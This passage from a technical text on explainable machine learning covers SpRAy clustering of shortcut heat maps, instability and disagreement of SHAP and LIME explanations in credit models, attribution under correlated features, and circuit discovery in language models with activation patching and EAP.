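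The corner ranks last in the average, although it supplies most of the score for every tagged picture. A model that gave the corner 0.16 in every picture would have the same average heat map. Covering the corner would lower that model's score by a sixth on all 100 pictures, but it would remove most of the first model's score on 20 pictures and leave the rest unchanged. Positive and negative scores can also cancel. If grass in the corner of the untagged pictures counted against a horse, with a score of −0.20, the corner's average would be zero.

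In the real case, the average heat map for horses was less misleading than this. It showed high relevance along the bottom and in the bottom left corner because the tags were nearly always in the same place. This pattern would have been much fainter if the tags had been scattered around the picture or had appeared in one horse picture in fifty. Even a bright corner in the average doesn't show how many pictures produced it, or which ones.

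An average heat map works well when a model relies on the same evidence every time. In almost every picture of a boat, the Fisher vector classifier recognised the boat by the water in the lower part, so the average heat map for boats is a fair description of the individual ones.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and his co-authors developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find strategies that a model uses on only some pictures. The method starts with a heat map for every picture in a class and groups the maps before anyone looks at them.

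It then shrinks each map to the same size. In the PASCAL study, this was a 20 × 20 grid, with the relevance inside each cell added up. Shrinking makes tall and wide pictures comparable and speeds up the later steps.

The next step builds a similarity graph in which each heat map is a point. Each map's nearest neighbours are the maps with the most similar cell values, and the number of neighbours is the logarithm of the number of pictures. The method links two maps if either is among the other's nearest neighbours.

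The number of groups comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph, known as the Laplacian:

$$L = D - W$$

Here $W$ has a 1 for every linked pair of maps and 0 otherwise, and $D$ has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The eigenvalue 0 occurs once for every separate piece of the graph. If six maps form two trios, with every pair linked within a trio and no links between the trios, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Adding one link between the trios changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now 0, but the second is still small and the largest jump comes after it. Groups in real data are rarely completely separate, so analysts look for this jump, called the eigengap, instead of counting zeros. An ordinary clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors to assign each map to a group. The PASCAL study used a normalised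 version of $L$, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of pictures.

Finally, a person looks at the pictures and heat maps in each group and works out what they have in common. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and fourth values, and the researchers identified four groups:

- pictures in which the relevance was on a horse and rider
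- portrait-format pictures with relevance on the tag
- pictures with relevance on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- landscape-format pictures with relevance on the tag

They ran the same analysis on the pictures themselves and on the neural network's heat maps. Both times the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which points to a single group. This suggests that the four groups reflect how the Fisher vector classifier used the pictures, and not only how the pictures looked.

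SpRAy also found a shortcut in the network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. For planes in flight, this often produced bands of plain blue at the top and bottom, and a small group of aeroplane heat maps had high relevance in those bands. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps from all 20 classes by hand.

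### Groups that are not strategies

Two of the four horse clusters involve the same strategy but contain photographs of different formats. They probably formed separately because squeezing tall and wide photographs into the same square grid changes the tag's shape and position. The number of clusters can therefore differ from the number of rules a model has learned.

The clustering settings also affect which groups appear. Linking each map to too few neighbours can split one group into several, and linking it to too many can merge a small group into a large one. Many clustering algorithms return as many groups as the analyst asks for, even when the points are spread evenly. For the PASCAL pictures, grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results, as did links weighted by distance, which makes the horse groups more credible.

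Groups can also come from the reference point. Lapuschkin and his co-authors used one LRP rule for networks that play Atari games, but switched to another in the lowest layer because the first would give black pixels, whose value is zero, no relevance however informative they were. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives black pixels no attribution, so clustering its heat maps could separate dark photographs from bright ones. In tabular data, a single yes/no feature can produce two clusters of SHAP values without any interaction, as shown earlier.

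Clustering can also miss strategies. A shortcut that a model uses on nearly every picture, like the water around the boats, may not form its own group. Two strategies can also produce nearly identical heat maps if they depend on the same part of a picture, such as the colour of some tissue and its texture. One remedy is to cluster the relevance of units in the network's inner layers, where such properties are more likely to be separate. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), which reviews ways of finding shortcuts in medical image models, says that with either kind of clustering a person still has to decide whether an unusual group is valid or spurious. That decision takes knowledge of the subject. For example, someone sorting photographs of equestrian events might not mind a model that uses hurdles to recognise horses.

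### Changing the picture

The hurdles also show why comparing groups of existing pictures isn't enough to establish what a classifier uses. The neural network recognised horses more often in pictures with hurdles, which suggests that it used them, but its heat maps showed the relevance on the horses and the riders' knees. Photographers tend to take jumping horses from the front, so the hurdle and the horse's pose occur together, and no comparison of existing photographs can fully separate their effects. Removing the hurdle from a picture and leaving the horse in place would separate them. For the Fisher vector classifier, the researchers tested the tag with edits like this, but their evidence for the hurdle is heat maps and recognition rates, so the case for the hurdle is weaker.

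They tested the aeroplane shortcut more thoroughly by replacing the repeated edge pixels with mirrored content, sky blue, a random colour or random noise, or by cropping the picture to a square. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, and noise lowered it most. On pictures of other things, sky-blue padding raised the score, more so when the bands were at the top and bottom than at the sides. This would be expected if the network treats plain sky above and below an object as evidence of an aeroplane.

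Editing a picture shows whether the classifier relies on the tag, because it changes one thing and the model's outputs can be compared before and after. The result doesn't depend on the explainer, its reference point or the clustering settings. A retouched corner may still confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the tag, but two of the results are evidence against this. Adding the tag to the car had the opposite effect from removing it from the horse, and the same retouching didn't affect the network. A few edited pictures can't show how often a shortcut matters, so an analyst should edit every picture in a suspicious group, along with a sample from outside it, and report how many predictions change.

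### Later attempts to cluster attributions

Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has over a million pictures. Earlier applications had mostly used datasets with hundreds of examples and still needed a lot of manual work.

Others have clustered SHAP values from tabular data. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) trained boosted decision trees on simulated data and found four clusters of SHAP values. One class contained two of the clusters, one with feature 0 positive and feature 1 negative, and the other with the signs reversed. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) reports a similar split within one simulated class for three kinds of classifier, but it clustered only one model's SHAP values and applied those groups to all three.

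In both studies the clusters helped separate examples that received the same label for different reasons. The clusters are weaker evidence that a model applies different rules to the two groups, because a linear model can produce the same pattern. Drawing a dependence plot, or rerunning the model with one value changed, would be a better test.

The most demanding recent test is *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). Delzer and Bender trained image classifiers on nine versions of five datasets, each with a misleading feature that usually went with the correct answer. In one version, the classifiers had to detect cancer in tissue samples from two hospitals whose images had different colour casts. Eight of the nine versions had 1,000 images for training and validation, and a combination that broke the pattern, such as cancer with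 the colour cast usually seen in healthy samples, made up only 1% of them. One tissue classifier was right on 99.0% of the validation images but only 55.3% of a test set in which all combinations were equally common.

Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to identify the pictures with the misleading feature, but could not get usable groups on four of the nine task versions. These included both versions of a hair-colour task in which the misleading feature was the person's gender, which affects many parts of a face. Some of the other versions needed extensive tuning of the network layer, the number of eigenvectors and the clustering algorithm. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the misleading feature could have found the same groups. This is a serious limitation because SpRAy is meant to find unknown shortcuts. The horse tag was a much easier target because it was small, always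 looked similar and appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures.

Correcting a classifier using poor groups can also lower its accuracy. Delzer and Bender tested a method that retrains a classifier to be less sensitive to the misleading feature, which requires labels showing which pictures have that feature. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, the method raised the average accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy. On a version of a simple task with coloured squares, the result was better with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the true labels (79.6%). Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to validation sets with only two pictures in each rare group, which are too few for choosing between models.

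Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which did best in their comparison, doesn't use clusters. It generates altered versions of each picture that change the classifier's answer, and a teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If only the misleading feature has changed, the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label. The method gave the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine versions, and in one smile-detection task with a misleading watermark it raised that average from 59.4% to 86.6%. The teacher was a second model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so the results depend on having a reliable teacher. On one version of the tissue task, the method left the average accuracy across groups at 75.4% and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

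## One loan applicant who gets several different explanations

One person can get different explanations of a model's prediction even when nothing about the model or the person has changed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German Credit, a dataset of about 1,000 loan applicants. An FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, gives one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. The first explanation ranks the credit amount, the applicant's existing credits and the length of the loan highest. A second run of the same explainer replaces all three with savings, checking account and credit history.

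Hwang and colleagues ran the explainer five times in all, and six features filled every top-three place.

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
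| Length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

The median score for existing credits is also the lowest of the five runs, so at least three runs scored this feature near zero. Another run gave it 0.084, one of the largest scores in the table. An applicant who saw only that run would think their other loans were a main reason for the refusal.

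The explainer was KernelSHAP, which sampled at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets of the sixteen features. It filled in absent features from 100 background rows, chosen at random for each run. But this applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the test data, three features each reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

### How often the top features change

Hwang and colleagues trained decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network on four datasets. They explained each test example five times, with new background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. Their main measure uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Two top-three lists that share two features have a Jaccard index of 2/4, or 0.5. The results below are for FT-Transformer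 with randomly chosen background rows.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Pairs of runs with different top threes | Pairs of runs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the first two datasets, most of the changes were further down the list. But on Give Me Some Credit, where the model predicts whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments, the top feature was not the same in all five runs for 67.7% of borrowers. Only 6.7% of borrowers in the data fell behind, so the model confidently predicts a low risk for many borrowers. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the feature scores are then small and close together, so a little noise can reorder them. Confident predictions generally had more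 stable explanations than uncertain ones, but on this dataset the reverse was true for several models.

Explanations look much more stable when they are compared by the straight-line distance between their scores. Hwang and colleagues used as a reference the typical distance between two random divisions of a total score of 0.4 among the features. The share of comparisons above this reference rounded to 0% for every dataset and model in their main results, but the reference is lenient. For ten features, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.125, while explanations for the Give Me Some Credit dataset with random background rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from one that used all the training data. Their reference for the top three features is strict by comparison. Any change exceeds it, even a swap between third and fourth place when the two scores are almost equal. The figures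 for the top feature are more informative because such a swap doesn't affect them.

Explanations differed less often when the explainer used more background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, the share fell to zero with all 313 training rows, because the explainer could also evaluate all 256 subsets of the eight features. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks differed even with the full training data, because the explainer was still sampling subsets. Choosing the 100 rows more carefully helped less. "Compress then explain", which picks rows that together resemble the whole dataset, lowered the rate of changes in the top feature on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0%, but slightly raised it on the two small datasets.

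Using cluster centres as the background made the runs nearly identical but often changed which features ranked in the top three. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the resulting top threes differed from the top three computed with all the training data, compared with 6% for random rows. With cluster centres, the explainer consistently measures attributions from a slightly different reference point. Judging explainers only by how well their runs agree would therefore favour the worst option here.

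For a fixed model, applicant and set of training data, there is only one set of exact SHAP values, and each run gives a noisy estimate of it. Hwang and colleagues therefore seem too generous in calling the different explanations "internally valid" when the differences come from random sampling. The lender needs a better estimate and doesn't have to choose among explanations. Hwang and colleagues stress the computing time, since explaining the 9,000 test borrowers once took about 24 hours on one graphics card. That is less than ten seconds per borrower, so a lender could easily do a dozen runs for one refused applicant.

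### Six measures of disagreement between explainers

When two explainers disagree because they calculate different things, more samples don't help. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree, meaning that the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one thought the scores were not directly comparable, since LIME gives coefficients and SHAP gives shares of a prediction.

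Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them take the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores from each explanation and count the features that meet a condition, as a share of $k$:

- Feature agreement counts features that are in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts features that are in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement counts features that are in both lists with the same sign.
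- Signed rank agreement counts features that are in both lists with the same position and sign.

The other two measures compare how two explanations rank a set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Here are two invented explanations of one loan decision.

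| Feature | First explainer | Second explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +0.30 (1st) | +0.25 (1st) |
| Debt | +0.22 (2nd) | −0.20 (2nd) |
| Savings | −0.15 (3rd) | −0.04 (5th) |
| Age | +0.08 (4th) | +0.12 (3rd) |
| Income | −0.03 (5th) | −0.10 (4th) |

With $k = 4$, the lists share late payments, debt and age, so feature agreement is 0.75. Late payments and debt have the same position, so rank agreement is 0.5. Late payments and age have the same sign, so sign agreement is also 0.5. Only late payments match in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. Over all five features, rank correlation is 0.7 and pairwise rank agreement is 0.8, but these high values can mislead because both measures ignore the change of sign for debt. Sign agreement can also mislead. It is 0.5 here even though only one of the three shared features changed sign, because it also counts a feature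 missing from one list as a disagreement.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explainers to models of COMPAS risk ratings, German Credit, news articles and photographs. They used enough samples for the scores to settle, and on COMPAS they calculated the SHAP values exactly, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement they found. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole regions of the picture. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

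Some of this disagreement should be expected. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two methods multiply a slope by a distance from a baseline. The two pairs can therefore give opposite signs and both be correct, as LIME and SHAP can on a linear model. The slopes are the better choice for a user who wants to know the effect of a small increase.

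Few practitioners seem to choose on these grounds. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When participants found that a pair disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was included, and gradients multiplied by the input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third (32%) were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky if the explanation is meant to show whether the model has learned something unexpected.

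Krishna and colleagues report that, among participants who had encountered such disagreements at work, 86% relied on personal rules of thumb or had no clear method for resolving them. The rest proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The figure comes from only 14 people, so it doesn't show how common this difficulty is.

### Separating noise from real differences

Repeating the explanation for the same applicants separates heterogeneity, the real differences between them, from estimation noise. Write the score of applicant $i$ in run $r$ as

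$$s_{ir} = \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ir}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the score the explainer would settle on with unlimited samples and $\varepsilon_{ir}$ is the error in that run. If the errors average zero and are independent between applicants, the variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(s) = \text{Var}(\theta) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

Suppose the scores from a single run have a standard deviation of 0.50 across applicants, and repeated runs on one applicant have a standard deviation of 0.30. If the noise is similar for everyone, the real spread is

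$$\sqrt{0.50^2 - 0.30^2} = \sqrt{0.16} = 0.40.$$

Noise therefore accounts for 36% of the variance, and the rest is heterogeneity. If some applicants have noisier scores than others, the analyst should repeat the runs for a sample of applicants and subtract the average of their variances from the overall variance. This corrects the overall spread, but each applicant's explanation is still noisy. An applicant whose settled score is +0.20 would still get a negative score in about a quarter of runs if the errors follow a normal distribution. Averaging nine runs cuts the noise to 0.30/√9 = 0.10 and the chance of the wrong sign to about 2%.

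This calculation can go wrong if all applicants in a run share the same background sample. In a linear model, a new background sample changes the mean that scores are measured from, which shifts every applicant's score by the same amount. If that is the only source of noise, a spread of 0.50 across applicants in one run comes entirely from real differences between them, even though repeated runs on one applicant vary by 0.30. Subtracting the noise variance would reduce the spread to 0.40, which is too low. The analyst can avoid this by drawing a separate background sample for each applicant, or by subtracting each run's average score before measuring the noise.

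### Rounded ages and a noise floor

Repeated runs also show whether a change in preprocessing matters. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on the Adult census data, then rounded everyone's age before passing it to the unchanged model. With three equal-width bins, for example, everyone under about 41 became 29.2 years old. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people with KernelSHAP and LIME, using both the exact and the rounded ages, and measured how far each person's score for age moved. Patel also reran each explainer on the exact ages, changing only the random seed, to measure how far the score moved from noise alone. The table gives the median movement from rounding as a multiple of this noise floor.

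| How age was rounded | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bins of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 bins of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 bins of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 bins with equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 bins with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 bins with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

Rounding moved KernelSHAP's scores by more than the noise in every case, but LIME's only with three bins. Without the noise floor, all six LIME results would have looked like effects of rounding. A value below 1 means that a user comparing two ordinary LIME runs couldn't tell the effect of rounding from noise. It doesn't rule out an effect, since Patel used the same random seed for the exact and rounded ages.

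At most 5.8% of people received a different predicted class, and the model's test accuracy barely changed. Yet between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bins, kept the same predicted class while the change in their SHAP score for age was larger than 95% of the changes from reseeding. So checking that a new preprocessing step preserves accuracy doesn't show that it preserves explanations. The rankings were much steadier than the scores. The typical person kept the same three features at the top in all six versions, so someone who reads only the top three would notice little difference.

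LIME's scores varied about five times as much as KernelSHAP's between runs, after scaling to make the two comparable, so its smaller response doesn't make it the more reliable explainer. Patel also proves that rounding has exactly the same effect on KernelSHAP as changing the person's age and the background ages while leaving the model alone. KernelSHAP was therefore responding to different inputs, and a large response may have been appropriate. The noise floor may be too low for ordinary use, because Patel describes the reruns as sampling new feature subsets and doesn't mention new background rows. The study covers one feature of one dataset with one kind of model, so the multiples themselves are unlikely to hold in other cases.

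Changing only background rows far from the applicant can reverse the sign of a SHAP score, according to the paper that introduced VARSHAP, an alternative to SHAP. In the loan model from the first section, someone with three inquiries, one more than average, gets +4. If a tenth of the applicants went from two inquiries to 22, the average would rise to four and the score would become −4, even though the model and everyone who resembles this applicant stayed the same. VARSHAP scores a feature by how much it reduces the variance of the model's output near the example, which makes it less sensitive to distant rows. It suits someone who wants to know which features matter near their own case, but it doesn't explain how they differ from the average applicant.

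### Two features that trade credit

Retraining changes the model, so scores can change even with an exact explainer. Hwang and colleagues compared the two sources of variation by changing either the training seed or the explainer's seed. Retraining generally changed explanations more on the two small datasets, and rerunning the explainer changed them more on the two large ones.

Nearly identical features make retraining especially unpredictable. Suppose a lender records income from a payslip, $x_1$, and from a tax return, $x_2$. Both are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.98. The best prediction is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, but one training run produces $3x_1 + x_2$ and another produces $x_1 + 3x_2$. The errors of these two models are $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, so both have the same mean squared error:

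$$\mathbb{E}[(x_1 - x_2)^2] = 2(1 - 0.98) = 0.04$$

This is tiny compared with the variance of the predictions, which is about 16. For an applicant who is one unit above average on both features, the SHAP values are +3 and +1 in the first model and +1 and +3 in the second. Both pairs add up to 4, so the prediction and the total credit for income are the same in both models, but the credit is split differently between the two records of income.

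In boosted trees, a feature's small early advantage can grow because each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If a random sample of rows makes the payslip slightly more useful for the first split, that split uses much of the information the payslip shares with the tax return, so the tax return has less to add. With another seed, the tax return may have the advantage instead. The trees in a random forest don't build on each other's errors, so these chance differences tend to even out. Lasso, a linear method that pushes small coefficients to zero, by contrast often keeps only one of the two features.

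*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) derives a formula for how unevenly boosted trees divide importance between two correlated features. Under idealised assumptions, the favoured feature is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, this ratio is 5.3. In the paper's simulations at that correlation, the favoured feature supplied only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits, depending on tree depth, so the formula describes the mechanism better than it predicts the size of the effect.

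### What the impossibility theorem proves

The preprint's main theorem concerns rankings of features by global importance. Caraker and colleagues want a ranking to have three properties. It should be faithful, meaning that it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do. It should be stable, which means the same for every trained model. And it should be complete, meaning that it has no ties. (This is not the completeness of SHAP and integrated gradients described earlier.)

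By the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two of the models order some pair of features differently. To prove this, suppose payslip income is more important than tax-return income in one model and less important in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say payslip income. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second.

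The proof is correct, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it with the proof software Lean. But it nearly restates its assumption, because one order can't be faithful to two models that rank the features in opposite orders. The substantive part is showing that training produces such pairs of models. If the data and the training method treat two features symmetrically, each should come first in half of the runs. Real features are rarely exactly symmetric, so how often their order changes between runs has to be measured.

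Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. The largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance changed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the maximum of 50%. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 swapped only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important. Correlated features therefore swap often only if they are also similarly important. Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 swapped more than 10% of the time. Some of this came from using different test data for each model, and the number fell to 102 when the training and test data stayed the same.

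They also used neural networks and KernelSHAP to separate the effect of retraining from sampling noise. Across 20 retrained networks, 380 of the 435 feature pairs changed order more than 10% of the time. When they kept one network and reran KernelSHAP 20 times with different sets of 50 background rows, only 47 pairs did, and only 18 did with 200 rows. The perimeter and area features changed order 40% of the time after retraining but never from sampling noise alone, so running the explainer for longer would not have fixed their order.

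Their remedy, called DASH, trains many models and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over them. This leaves equally important features nearly tied. According to the preprint's opening summary, using 25 models reduces changes in feature order to below 1%, but that figure comes from simulated data. For the perimeter and area features, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. It was zero with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models. If each average used different models, there was only one possible average of 50 and no second one to compare it with.

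Whether a lender should average attributions across models depends on what the attributions are for. A refusal letter that names income as the main reason is accurate if the model that made the decision relied on income, even if another training seed would have made the ratio of debt to income the main reason. Caraker and colleagues give this example and call the stated reason a coin flip. But an average over 25 models would describe a decision procedure the lender didn't use. Averaging is better for claims about borrowers in general, or for deciding which of two data sources to stop paying for.

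### A stable ranking of unstable explanations

A global importance score can stay the same after retraining while the explanations behind it change completely. Let $A_x$ be the absolute score of a feature for person $x$, which depends on the training run, and let $D_x$ be its difference from that person's average over training runs. The feature's global importance is the mean of $A_x$ over $n$ people, so its variance between training runs is

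$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_x D_x\right)^2\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_x D_x^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \text{Var}(A_x).$$

The variance of the average score is at most the average of the individual scores' variances, whether or not different people's scores are correlated, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

Global importance can be much more stable than the individual explanations it averages. Suppose the absolute score for income is 1 for Ann and 3 for Ben after one training run, and 3 for Ann and 1 for Ben after another. The score for debt is always 1.5. Income has a global importance of 2 both times and ranks above debt. But the top feature changes from debt to income for Ann and from income to debt for Ben, which a bank would miss if it checked only the global ranking.

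Caraker and colleagues go further and claim that, on average, two features change order at least as often in individual explanations as in the global ranking. They reason that averaging over people reduces the noise without changing the gap between the features. This doesn't follow, because the gaps can have opposite signs for different people and cancel in the average.

| | Ann: income | Ann: debt | Ben: income | Ben: debt | Average: income | Average: debt |
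|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 5.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| Second run | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.95 | 3.00 |

Income is always first for Ann and debt is always first for Ben, yet the global order changes. If the two global orders are equally likely, the global ranking is as unstable as it can be.

The claim can fail even if the average gaps are equal. Suppose income leads debt by 1 point on average for both Ann and Ben. Ann's gap never varies, while Ben's is normally distributed across training runs with a standard deviation of 10. The order never reverses for Ann and reverses 46% of the time for Ben, an average of 23%. The gap between the two features' global importances also averages 1 point but has a standard deviation of 5, so the global order reverses 42% of the time. The claim holds if everyone has the same average gap and the same amount of normally distributed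 noise, but a model that treats people differently is unlikely to meet that condition.

The lender can't tell whether individual explanations are stable by checking whether the global ranking changes between training runs. To find out whether Ann's explanation depends on the training seed, the lender has to retrain the model with several different seeds and explain Ann's prediction each time.

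## Language-model circuits found by averaging over prompts

Attribution can also divide a model's output among its internal connections. Researchers use this to find circuits in language models. A circuit is a subset of these connections said to carry out a given task. To find one, researchers score every connection on many prompts, average the scores and keep the connections with the largest averages. This ranking is built from per-example attributions, so it can mislead in the same ways as a ranking of features.

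The models are transformers. They consist of attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read, so each component has a possible connection to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that most of these studies use, has 32,491 such connections.

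### Scoring one connection

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, give the example prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". The task, called indirect object identification, is to continue the prompt with "Mary". A common measure of success is $M$, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

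To score a connection, researchers write an altered prompt in which someone else, say Anna, gives the bottle. The model then has no reason to prefer Mary to John. They run the model on this prompt and record the signal on every connection. They then run the original prompt again, but make the chosen connection carry its signal from the altered prompt. This technique is activation patching, and the connection's score is the change in $M$:

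$$S_e = M(\text{original prompt, } e \text{ patched}) - M(\text{original prompt})$$

Suppose $M$ is 3.0 on the original prompt and 2.4 after the swap. The score is −0.6, so the connection supplied 0.6 of Mary's lead over John. (Some papers reverse the sign.)

The score depends on the altered prompt, much as a SHAP value depends on the background data. If the altered prompt changed "bottle" to "book" and kept the names the same, connections that carry information only about the names would score about zero.

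### A faster estimate

Exact scores need two runs of the model for every connection and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores for a prompt from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. It multiplies the change in a connection's signal by the gradient of $M$ with respect to that signal:

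$$\hat S_e = (a'_e - a_e)\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}$$

Here $a_e$ is the signal on the original prompt and $a'_e$ is the signal on the altered one. If the signal is a single number that falls from 2.0 to 0.5, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is −0.75. The exact score could differ, for example −0.6, because the gradient may change as the signal falls.

EAP-IG reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, an idea taken from integrated gradients. One version takes these steps between the prompts' input representations, and another takes them between the internal signals. A third version, "clean-corrupted", needs less computation because it averages only the gradients at the two prompts.

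EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the signal's total change, which goes wrong if the signal changes faster in some steps than in others. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a variant called CEAP that multiplies the gradient at each step by the signal's change in that step. In their example, a connection's signal changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three equal steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is what CEAP gives. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 2/3 by the total change of 5/3 and gets 1.11. It therefore wrongly ranks this connection above a second one, which has a true effect of 1 and which both methods score correctly. The scores printed in the paper are three times as large, which doesn't affect the order. The paper's proof that CEAP gets the order right covers only effects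 that add up, but effects in a real network also interact.

### Averages that cancel or combine

Researchers then average each connection's scores over the prompts and keep the connections whose averages are furthest from zero. Positive and negative scores can cancel in these averages, unlike in the usual ranking of features, which averages absolute values. Here are invented scores for four connections on two types of prompt, with each type making up half of the dataset.

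| Connection | Type 1 prompts | Type 2 prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |
| C | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| D | −0.7 | +0.7 | 0 |

A circuit of three connections would contain A, B and C, although the model never uses both B and C on the same prompt. It would leave out D, which has a large effect on every prompt.

### How much scores and circuits vary

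In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. They used three tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than. In subject-verb agreement, the model has to choose between singular and plural verbs. In Greater-Than, the prompt gives the year an event began, such as 1345, and the model has to complete the end date with a later year.

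They calculated exact scores only for GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks. They report each connection's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its scores across prompts divided by the absolute value of their mean. This ratio was often near 0.5 for the exact scores and above 1 for EAP. EAP's scores were generally less spread out than the exact ones, but also smaller.

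Méloux and colleagues attribute the difference to approximation noise. Unlike the sampling noise in KernelSHAP, this noise can't be reduced by rerunning the method, because EAP gives the same scores every time for the same pair of prompts. Its errors average out over prompts only if they fall equally above and below the exact score.

An average can be reliable even when the coefficient of variation is 1. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by 10, or about 10% of the mean. The cut-off for including connections in the circuit is a bigger problem. If the last connection included has an average of 0.50 and the next one has 0.49, an error of 10% can easily reverse their order, and with thousands of connections there may be many such near-ties.

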